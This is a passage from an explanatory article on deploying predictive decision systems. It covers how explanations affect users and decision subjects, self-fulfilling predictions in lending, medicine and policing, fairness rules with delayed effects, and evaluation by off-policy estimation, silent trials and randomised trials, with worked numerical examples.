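These people took care over the task. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one, close to the AI's 73%, and those who decided fastest were no less accurate than the rest. But the figures include people who saw no explanation, so they are evidence that the AI's suggestions helped, but not that its explanations did.

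People took about four times as long to make their final choice with a text explanation as with none, and about three times as long with a bar chart. When the AI agreed with their first choice, they took roughly half as long as when it disagreed. The hidden instruction appeared in a case where the AI agreed with every participant, which may be why so many missed it.

Reading explanations only when one disagrees with the model saves time, but it is a poor safeguard. A loan officer who shares a model's prejudice will tend to agree with its decisions, and so will have little reason to read an explanation that could expose the prejudice. Applicants are the people most likely to read the reasons for a refusal closely.

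### People subject to the decision

An explanation should help applicants judge a decision and respond to it sensibly. Decision accuracy is the wrong measure of this because applicants are not using the explanation to decide whether to follow advice. A study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin instead measured trust and the intention to appeal. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026), 859 adults in the UK imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

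On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation, but both averages were still above the midpoint of 4.

The researchers present the results as a way to strengthen trust in the courts. Fewer appeals can be a benefit because someone who lost for good reasons may save money and months of worry, and courts have more time for other cases. But a person with a strong case for appeal loses their chance of a remedy if an explanation persuades them to give up.

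A fall in appeals cannot show whether explanations helped the people who received them. Suppose 100 people lose in court and 20 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60 people appeal, including 12 of those wrongly judged. With explanations, 45 appeal. If the explanations discourage everyone equally, only 9 of the 45 appeals concern wrong rulings, and three more mistakes go unchallenged. If they help people recognise whether the court made a mistake, perhaps 18 of the 45 do. A better experiment would give some participants a ruling with a detectable error and test whether explanations make them more likely to appeal.

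There is some reason to expect that explanations discourage people with good and bad cases alike. The researchers found that feeling treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. A polite, clear explanation could probably produce that feeling even if it was unfaithful. The participants were imagining a case, though, and people facing a real loss might read explanations more critically.

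Respect still has value of its own. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish two reasons for letting people contest a court's decision: to correct errors and to respect their dignity. An explanation that makes people feel respected but leaves them unable to find a mistake serves only the second purpose. The CJEU based the right to an explanation on people's ability to contest decisions, so an explanation that only increases trust would not satisfy it.

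*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people also need justifications, or reasons why a decision and the system behind it should be acceptable. These would help people choose how to object. For example, an applicant who finds a wrong entry in their file can ask the lender to correct it, but one who objects to any use of postcodes might do better to complain to a regulator.

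Some people cannot use the usual explanations. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users and found only one that included participants who reported a visual impairment. The studies most often tested SHAP and LIME. Software usually presents the results of these methods as charts, which a screen reader may not be able to convey. The researchers' own early tests suggest that people with sight loss understand simple explanations better than detailed ones.

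## How acting on predictions changes what is predicted

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, and the higher payments can then cause the default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Deployers usually notice the effect when new data no longer match their model, and they respond by retraining it. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining settles on a single model, but that model may be accurate only because its own predictions caused harm.

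### A forecast that doubles defaults

Suppose a lender makes one forecast, θ, for the share of its borrowers who will default, and charges more interest the higher θ is. With a forecast of 0 and the lowest interest rate, 10% of borrowers would still default. Higher rates push more of them into default, so the actual share is

0.1 + 0.5θ

The lender begins with a forecast of 0.1. Every year it retrains, which here means replacing the forecast with the share that actually defaulted.

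| Year | Forecast | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.1875 |
| Eventually | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The forecast stops changing at 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The model is now calibrated, meaning that the share of people who default matches the forecast, so checking its forecasts against the records would reveal no error. Yet defaults are twice as common as they would be at θ = 0.

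Perdomo and colleagues describe this kind of reaction with a distribution map, D(θ). The symbol θ stands for all of a model's parameters, of which this lender has only one. D(θ) is the distribution of people's inputs and outcomes that results when a deployer acts on the model. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ]

Here Z is the record of a random person under D(θ), and the loss ℓ measures the model's error on that record.

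A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that its use has produced. Retraining therefore leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each model judged on the data that its own use would produce. The two can be different models, as they are for this lender. With squared error, the loss is (1 − θ)² for a borrower who defaults and θ² for one who repays, so

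- at θ = 0.2, the risk is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16
- at θ = 0, the risk is 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × 0² = 0.10

The risk is 0.1 + 0.3θ, so the optimal forecast is 0. This forecast is false, since 10% of borrowers default even then, but it has a lower error than the calibrated forecast because borrowers are easier to predict when defaults are rarer. A lender that insisted on calibration would choose the more harmful model.

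Low error is no safer as a goal. It favours borrowers in this example only because higher interest raises their default rate only slightly. If the default rate were 0.1 + 0.9θ, the lender could forecast that everybody will default and charge interest accordingly, and everybody would. That forecast has an error of 0, compared with 0.10 for a forecast that nobody will default. It is stable, optimal and perfectly calibrated, even though every borrower defaults. A lender that cares about defaults has to measure them separately from forecast error.

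### When retraining settles down

Retraining converges on a single stable model, according to the main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one set of data into the other. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger γ keeps the retrained model closer to the old one, and a larger ε lets it move further away.

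For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. The lender's ε is 0.5, because raising the forecast by 0.1 raises defaults by 0.05. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is also 0.5. The forecasts in the table fit this bound, since they are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 away from 0.2.

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) gives examples of what ε depends on in practice. For a traffic app, ε is roughly proportional to the number of users, and for a credit model, it is larger when applicants can change their inputs more easily.

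If ε is too large, retraining may never settle. For example, an app might forecast the chance of a jam on a road. If the forecast is below 50%, every driver takes the road and jams it. If it is 50% or more, they all stay away and the road is clear. An app that retrains on yesterday's traffic will alternate between forecasting a certain jam and a clear road, and will be wrong every day. No stable forecast exists, though 50% is optimal. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses how quickly retraining can become unstable when a small change in the model makes the data jump. This is relevant to lenders because a small change in a score can move an applicant across a threshold.

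Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Only a small bound assures a deployer that a stable model is close to an optimal one. For the lender, the bound is 1, the full range of possible forecasts, so it does not limit how far apart the two models can be.

### Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine

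Some predictions come true because people act on them, and others fail for the same reason. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt extra care that prevents the return. Ordinary accuracy measures count the first forecast as correct and the second as wrong, regardless of whether acting on them harmed or helped the patient.

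van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine this problem with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and it keeps the treatment for patients with good prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now withholds the treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

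The following invented figures, for 100 patients of each kind, show what a check of the model's accuracy would find.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 50 | 20 |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Although thirty more patients die, the model appears to have improved. The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks survivors above those who die. This ranking improves because the patients the model placed at the bottom have lost their treatment. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 on this measure even without extreme treatment effects.

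A hospital that watches only accuracy might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is saving lives. If the hospital starts treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the model's accuracy falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this may sometimes explain poor results for deployed models, such as those in the outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis tool. Patients whom an alert had saved from sepsis would not count as cases, so missed cases would make up a larger share of those that remained. This explanation would still need to be checked for Epic's tool.

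Calibration does not solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if the same model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has had no effect on outcomes, because either the doctors treat everyone as before or their changes in treatment make no difference. This result does not apply to the lender's final forecast of 0.2, which became calibrated only through retraining, after defaults had risen.

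The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real wards are more complicated, so a hospital can't infer harm or benefit from a change in accuracy alone. But the simple case is enough to show that a model that stays accurate isn't necessarily safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that guidance from American and European medicines regulators on monitoring AI still focuses on predictive performance. They recommend that hospitals track treatments and patient outcomes, and ideally test a model in a randomised trial before using it.

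### Feedback in policing records

In policing, a feedback loop can arise even if predictions have no effect on crime. Police discover crimes mainly where they patrol, and those discoveries become the data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Every morning the officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

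Predictive policing can be modelled as an urn containing balls of a different colour for each district. Districts with more balls get more patrols, and the crimes those patrols discover add more balls of the same colour. If a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the officer ends up spending practically all patrols in the second. Even with equal crime rates, the split settles at a random proportion, not reliably at half and half. That proportion depends on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start, so old records can have a permanent influence.

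Ensign and colleagues then used data from Oakland, California. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so patrols assigned in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first district. In the simulation, that district's share of patrol time rose to 100%.

Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the officer is. These reports weaken the loop without eliminating it. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols. This error is much smaller, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police were using at the time. Its allocations varied greatly between runs and stayed vulnerable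 to feedback even with many reported crimes.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries. If the officer spends 90% of days in one district, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. Districts with equal crime rates then contribute equally to the data. With this correction, the simulated patrols moved to about the right proportions. The correction relies on officers being equally good at discovering crime in both districts, and the researchers warn that it may fail otherwise.

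Lenders and employers have a similar gap in their records, since they see results only for the people they accepted. If a model wrongly rejects people of a certain kind, its users collect no evidence of the mistake, and retraining cannot correct it.

### Changing the inputs to pass

People who know how a model judges them may change what it sees. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. In their credit simulation, applicants weigh a lower predicted risk against the effort of altering their inputs, which costs

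(x′ − x)² / 2ε

for a change from x to x′. The best choice is to move each changeable input by ε times its coefficient. If ε is 0.1, an applicant moves an input with a coefficient of 2 by 0.2, and one with a coefficient of 0.5 by only 0.05. The inputs that the lender relies on most therefore become distorted most. The simulation assumes that these changes have no effect on whether anyone repays, so the lender sees better applications from the same borrowers.

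People can learn from an explanation which inputs to change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a family who learn that the number of books at home is an important input to a model that predicts students' success. They buy books, which might get their child into university. If other families do the same, the number of books no longer distinguishes households that value learning from those that just want a better prediction. A retrained model would give it less weight, and buying books would no longer help later families.

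Counterfactual explanations are more exact, and so more useful to someone who wants to cheat. An applicant who learns that a debt ratio of 0.05 would have led to approval could pay off debts or move them into a relative's name until the loan comes through. The lender's model would give the applicant the same score either way, but only paying off the debts makes repayment more likely.

Withholding explanations can make inputs harder to game, but it also protects errors from challenge. The danger of explaining depends on how easily people can fake an input. A lender can check income against tax records and drop inputs like the number of books. People other than loan applicants can also gain from faking inputs. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a patient exaggerates symptoms because the hospital gives more follow-up care to people it classes as high-risk, and that patient may need the care.

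### Lending rules that lower credit scores

A rule designed to protect a group can harm it through the same kind of feedback. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that lends to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores on average. Borrowers' scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. The researchers asked what happens to the poorer group's average score under three policies:

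- The bank maximises its profit.
- The bank maximises its profit but must approve the same share of applicants in both groups, a rule known as demographic parity.
- The bank maximises its profit but must approve the same share of those who would repay in both groups, a rule known as equality of opportunity.

Suppose that repaying adds 50 points to a credit score and defaulting removes 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank, like the earlier lender, gains 1,000 euros from a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default, it again breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. The poorer group has 300 members, divided into three equal parts.

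| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +250 | +27.5 |
| 75% | −250 | +12.5 |
| 30% | −2,500 | −55 |

A bank free to maximise profit lends only to the top third, and the group's average score rises by about 9 points. If a rule requires it to lend to the middle third as well, the average rises by 13 points instead. If the rule requires it to lend to everyone, the average falls by 5 points, because defaults in the bottom third outweigh the gains. Liu and colleagues call the graph of the average score change against the share of the group receiving loans the outcome curve. It rises as lending increases, peaks and then falls, eventually below zero.

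Either fairness rule can put the poorer group anywhere on the curve. Demographic parity is most likely to overshoot when that group is small, because lending too much to it then costs the bank less than turning away good customers in the larger group. Equality of opportunity often leads to more cautious lending, but not always to better results. It can even make the bank lend less to the poorer group than it would for profit alone, when the bank already approves a higher share of reliable borrowers in that group than in the other.

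The profit-maximising bank never lowers the group's average score in this model, but only because the model assumes that a default hurts the bank more than the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment. The model also assumes that a refusal doesn't harm the applicant's score, and the score doesn't measure the effect of being refused a loan for a car or a course. Fairness rules look better if the bank underestimates the poorer group, because it then lends that group too little without them. Liu and colleagues propose an alternative in which the bank gives up a fixed amount of profit to raise the group's average score as far as possible. For the group in the table, that would mean lending to the middle third but no further.

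*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) identifies conditions under which a fairer lending rule is also better for the bank. Lending to applicants just below the break-even point costs the bank very little, and those who repay return with higher scores and become profitable customers. A bank that gives no weight to fairness refuses these applicants and never gains their later business. On American credit score data, once borrowers' scores had changed, policies that gave fairness only a small weight were worse than some fairer policy for either the bank or applicants, and better for neither. The comparison covers the bank's results only after the scores change, so it leaves out the cost of the first loans. It supports a modest increase in lending, within the range where the outcome curve of Liu and colleagues is also still rising.

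The result depends on how the bank measures success. When Valdrighi and colleagues replaced profit with a measure based on accuracy, the bank could gain from defaults as well, because a borrower who has defaulted is easier to classify next time, as a clear refusal, than one near the threshold. The bank's measured performance can therefore improve because some customers are worse off, as happened with the lender that predicted every borrower would default.

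### What a job centre can still learn

Some deployers make predictions so that they can prevent the predicted outcome. A job centre, for example, predicts long-term unemployment to find people who need training, and if the training works, they get jobs. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) investigates how this affects the centre's ability to learn from its own records. Suppose the German employment agency tries a model in Bavaria and wants to know how well it would work nationwide. The Bavarian records describe people who have already reacted to the model, and people elsewhere will react to it too.

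Rodemann and colleagues derived upper limits on how much worse such a model can do on new people than on its training data. The limits grow with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the model's good results on the sample are misleading.

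They illustrated the limits with German labour market records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had changed in at least one recorded respect 14 days later. With 95% probability, the retrained model's error on the wider population would exceed its training error by no more than 0.3. The changes account for 0.29 of this, and the limited sample size for 0.01. Error is measured in logarithmic loss. Giving every jobseeker a 50% chance would score 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin.

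In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, Rodemann and colleagues simulated sending between 1% and 50% of the sample to training, starting with those at highest risk. The guarantee became weaker as the centre trained more people. They describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

These figures illustrate the mathematics and don't measure a job centre's performance. The records contain no past predictions, so nobody can tell which of the 1,816 changes a prediction caused, and the simulation assumes that every training course leads to a job. A weaker guarantee also doesn't prove that the model's actual error grows. The practical advice still seems sound. A deployer that doesn't know how people will react should keep the model it trained before anyone had reacted, and use the later records to estimate how large the reaction is.

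### Not knowing the reaction in advance

All these analyses depend on how people and institutions respond to a model, which a deployer rarely knows before using it. Perdomo and colleagues expect D(θ) to be unknown. Retraining does not require knowing D(θ), since the deployer only has to collect new data each time. But the lender in the example learns from real borrowers, and more of them default every year until the forecast settles. The lender also cannot confirm in advance that the forecast will settle, because ε is a limit on the reaction to every possible model, including those the lender has never used.

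Finding the optimal model is harder still. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a model can be checked for stability by retraining it on the data its use produced, whereas proving it optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce. After two years, the lender has seen default rates of 0.15 at a forecast of 0.1 and 0.175 at a forecast of 0.15. A straight line through these points correctly gives a default rate of 0.1 at a forecast of 0. However, the lender has no evidence that the relationship is linear down to 0, and a recession in the second year would have changed the line's slope.

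Knowing how a prediction affects the outcome can reduce the problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could predict the risk of default at each interest rate, instead of a single risk. The bank would then see that the rates it charges contribute to defaults. They consider it harder to deal with customers who change their behaviour in response to the model. Earlier models can also have lasting effects, since someone who defaulted under last year's model still has the default on file this year. The standard theory leaves out these effects because it assumes that a population reacts to each model as if it were the first.

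De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, would give up the search for a stable point. Drawing on fifteen years of applied work, largely in government, they argue that an organisation should judge a model by whether using it improves on what the organisation does now, even if that is a crude rule or nothing at all. In one of their examples, researchers compared a system for reducing pretrial detention with the rule that court services already used to set priorities. This standard is more useful to a deployer than an equilibrium that may take years to reach and may be a bad one. But once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the organisation has to record the results of its old practice before it switches, or keep the old practice running for some of the people it serves.

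## Estimating the effects of a decision rule

An organisation can sometimes estimate the effects of a new decision rule from records of past decisions. It can also try the rule on some people before applying it to everyone. Either way, it first has to choose which outcome to predict and measure, and a poor choice can do harm even if the predictions are accurate.

### Predicting cost instead of need

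American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They choose the patients using commercial risk scores. By industry estimates, scores of this kind are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

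The hospital automatically selected patients whose risk scores from the algorithm were above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, although race was not an input. The difference arose because the developer trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient would be. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty and distrust keep people from getting care. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the share of Black patients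 among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
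| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these targets, and each model was reasonably good at finding patients who scored high on the other two. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. Testing the original algorithm against its own target would not have revealed the problem, because it predicted cost accurately. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

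### Who is at risk and who would benefit

A perfect forecast of illness would still not show which patients the programme helps. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Risk and benefit are different quantities:

risk = P(bad outcome without help)

benefit = P(bad outcome without help) − P(bad outcome with help)

Suppose a school can tutor 100 pupils and has at least that many in each of three groups.

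| Pupils | Drop out without tutoring | Drop out with tutoring | Dropouts prevented by tutoring 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often absent | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| Failing mathematics | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Doing well | 3% | 2% | 1 |

A risk score would direct the tutors to pupils who are often absent, many of whom would also miss the tutoring. Tutoring the pupils who are failing mathematics instead would prevent five times as many dropouts.

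Benefit is harder to estimate, because nobody sees how the same pupil would have done otherwise. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that helping the people at highest risk tends to do more good than choosing at random. Real datasets often held too little information to show who would benefit most. When the researchers simulated more accurate estimates of benefit, targeting by benefit did better than targeting by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping people at high risk. A risk score is therefore a reasonable fallback for an organisation that cannot estimate benefit.

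### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender's records lack repayment outcomes for refused applicants, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) notes that models trained only on approved loans perform worse on the whole population of applicants.

Lenders often guess the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. The simplest guess is that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded facts. This fails if staff also used facts that nobody recorded. Suppose a loan officer interviews 100 applicants with identical files, approves 50 and refuses the 50 who seemed evasive. If 45 of the approved applicants repay, the simplest guess is that 90% of the refused applicants would have repaid too, which is too high if the officer judged them well. *How Costly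 is Noise?* (2021) uses better evidence, tracking how refused applicants repaid other debts through their credit reports. This evidence is still indirect, since someone may keep up with a small credit card bill but not a large loan.

Courts have the same problem with defendants whom judges keep in jail. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews how a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with it. Judges received cases at random, so strict and lenient judges had similar defendants. The outcomes of people released by lenient judges are therefore evidence about some of those jailed by strict judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions. Using simulations, they estimated that following their algorithm, which no judge had used, could reduce crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or the number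 of people jailed by up to 41.9%.

### Learning about a new rule from old decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how a new rule would perform. It is easiest when the old decisions were partly random. Suppose a lender had 100 borderline applicants and approved 25 of them at random. Of these, 20 repaid, earning the lender 1,000 euros each, and 5 defaulted, costing it 3,000 euros each. The loans made 20,000 − 15,000 = 5,000 euros. Every applicant had a 25% chance of approval, so each approved applicant represents four applicants. Dividing 5,000 by 0.25 gives an estimate of 20,000 euros for approving all 100.

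The general formula, known as inverse-propensity weighting, is

estimated total = Σ m_i × r_i / p_i

where r_i is the result for person i, and p_i is the probability that the old rule would make the decision it made about them. The value of m_i is 1 if the new rule would make the same decision and 0 if not. In the example, the 75 refused applicants drop out because the new rule would approve them.

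The weights matter most when some people had a better chance than others. Suppose the lender had instead favoured applicants with steady jobs.

| | Applicants | Chance of approval | Results of approved loans | Profit | Profit divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 50 | 0.5 | 22 repaid, 3 defaulted | +13,000 | +26,000 |
| No steady job | 50 | 0.1 | 3 repaid, 2 defaulted | −3,000 | −30,000 |

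The 30 loans made 10,000 euros, so simple scaling would predict a profit of about 33,000 euros from approving everyone. The weighted estimate is a loss of 4,000 euros, because it counts the few borrowers without steady jobs in proportion to their group's share of all applicants.

Such estimates can be very uncertain. In the first example, one more default would have lowered the estimate from 20,000 to 4,000 euros. If the lender had approved only 5% of applicants, one loan defaulting instead of being repaid would have changed the estimate by 80,000 euros. The lender also has to know the probabilities. If loan officers used their own judgement, an analyst must estimate p_i from the files, and any reasons the officers did not record will bias the result.

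No estimate is possible for people whom the old rule never approved. Their p_i for approval is 0, so the formula would divide by zero, and a different formula would not help because the records contain no evidence about what happens when such people are approved. If a lender has always refused applicants with scores below −1, its records are equally consistent with the next 100 such applicants all repaying, for a profit of 100,000 euros, and all defaulting, for a loss of 300,000. A statistical model can extend the pattern from applicants with higher scores, but the lender cannot tell from its records whether the pattern continues below −1.

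The lender could start approving a few of these people at random. If the prediction is right, approving the refused applicant with a 20% chance of repaying would cost the lender 2,200 euros on average, and the applicant would probably default. Random approvals make more sense near the threshold, where mistakes cost less. A court could hardly release people at random if every judge considers them dangerous.

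### From silent running to a trial

*AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation and silent trials as ways to choose a medical model before paying for a randomised trial. In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about current patients, but staff do not see the predictions, so a bad one cannot harm anyone.

Running a model silently can expose faults that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

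A silent trial measures only how well a model predicts, because nobody acts on its output. It also doesn't solve the selective labels problem, because a lender that runs a new model silently still sees repayment only for people the old rule approved. Practice varies, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and oversee AI, reports that there is no formal guidance for silent evaluation in healthcare.

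The next step is usually a staged release, in which the system affects decisions at a few branches or wards first. This limits the damage if something goes wrong. If the deployer chooses the order at random, the sites still waiting also provide a fair comparison. Comparing one place before and after a change gives weaker evidence. For example, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, in 2014 along with other changes to its bail policy. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. This is evidence about the reforms as a whole, and it does not show how much the score contributed.

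A randomised trial can isolate the system's effect. Researchers randomly choose which cases the system influences, so those cases and the rest should otherwise be alike, and any large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the system's use. The trial tests the system as staff use it, including whether they follow its advice and whether their actions help.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

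*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 105,934 women had either standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sending some to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
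| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome because they are closer than sensitivity to what matters to patients. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. The trial therefore shows that AI screening was not much worse on this measure, but not whether it was better.

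The improvement in accuracy was clearer than the benefit to patients. The published rates imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers than standard screening (roughly 338 compared with 262), but that only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. The results do not include deaths, so they do not show how many women benefited. The reduction in workload is more certain, because earlier results reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* showed that radiologists did 44% less screen reading.

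### Risk scores shown to judges

Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The assessment uses age, the current charge and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. At each first hearing, a court official (called a judge in some of the papers) decided whether to require cash bail. The official saw the ratings and the recommendation in only a random half of the hearings.

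Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that showing officials the score changed their decisions modestly. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the official saw the score, compared with 58% when the official did not. But across all ratings, 28% of people whose official saw the score were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of those whose official did not. The researchers also found no significant change in violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

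*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 cases to test whether the score made decisions more accurate. It considers two kinds of error: releasing without bail someone who then causes trouble, and requiring bail from someone who would have caused none. Nobody can observe the second kind, but the trial allows a comparison. Suppose that, in each group of 100 people, an unknown number U would cause no trouble if released without bail.

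| | Released, no trouble | Released, trouble | Unnecessary bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without score | 55 | 15 | U − 55 | U − 40 |
| With score | 58 | 14 | U − 58 | U − 44 |

Random assignment makes U the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the score would prevent 4 errors in this invented case whatever U is. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They could calculate only a range for how well the score would do if it made the decisions alone, but that was enough to show that it would require unnecessary bail more often than the official did. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, would too, though that result is weak evidence about current models.

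One likely reason for the lack of effect is weak prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial risk tools, including this one, had areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. In Dane County, people with high ratings missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Another likely reason is that bail rarely changed behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave without bail but not with it. Bail would make no difference to the other 95%, even if the score predicted perfectly who would misbehave. If the score moved 13 in every 100 people with a rating of 5 onto bail, and bail changed the behaviour of 5% of those, it would prevent misbehaviour in fewer than 1 case in 100.

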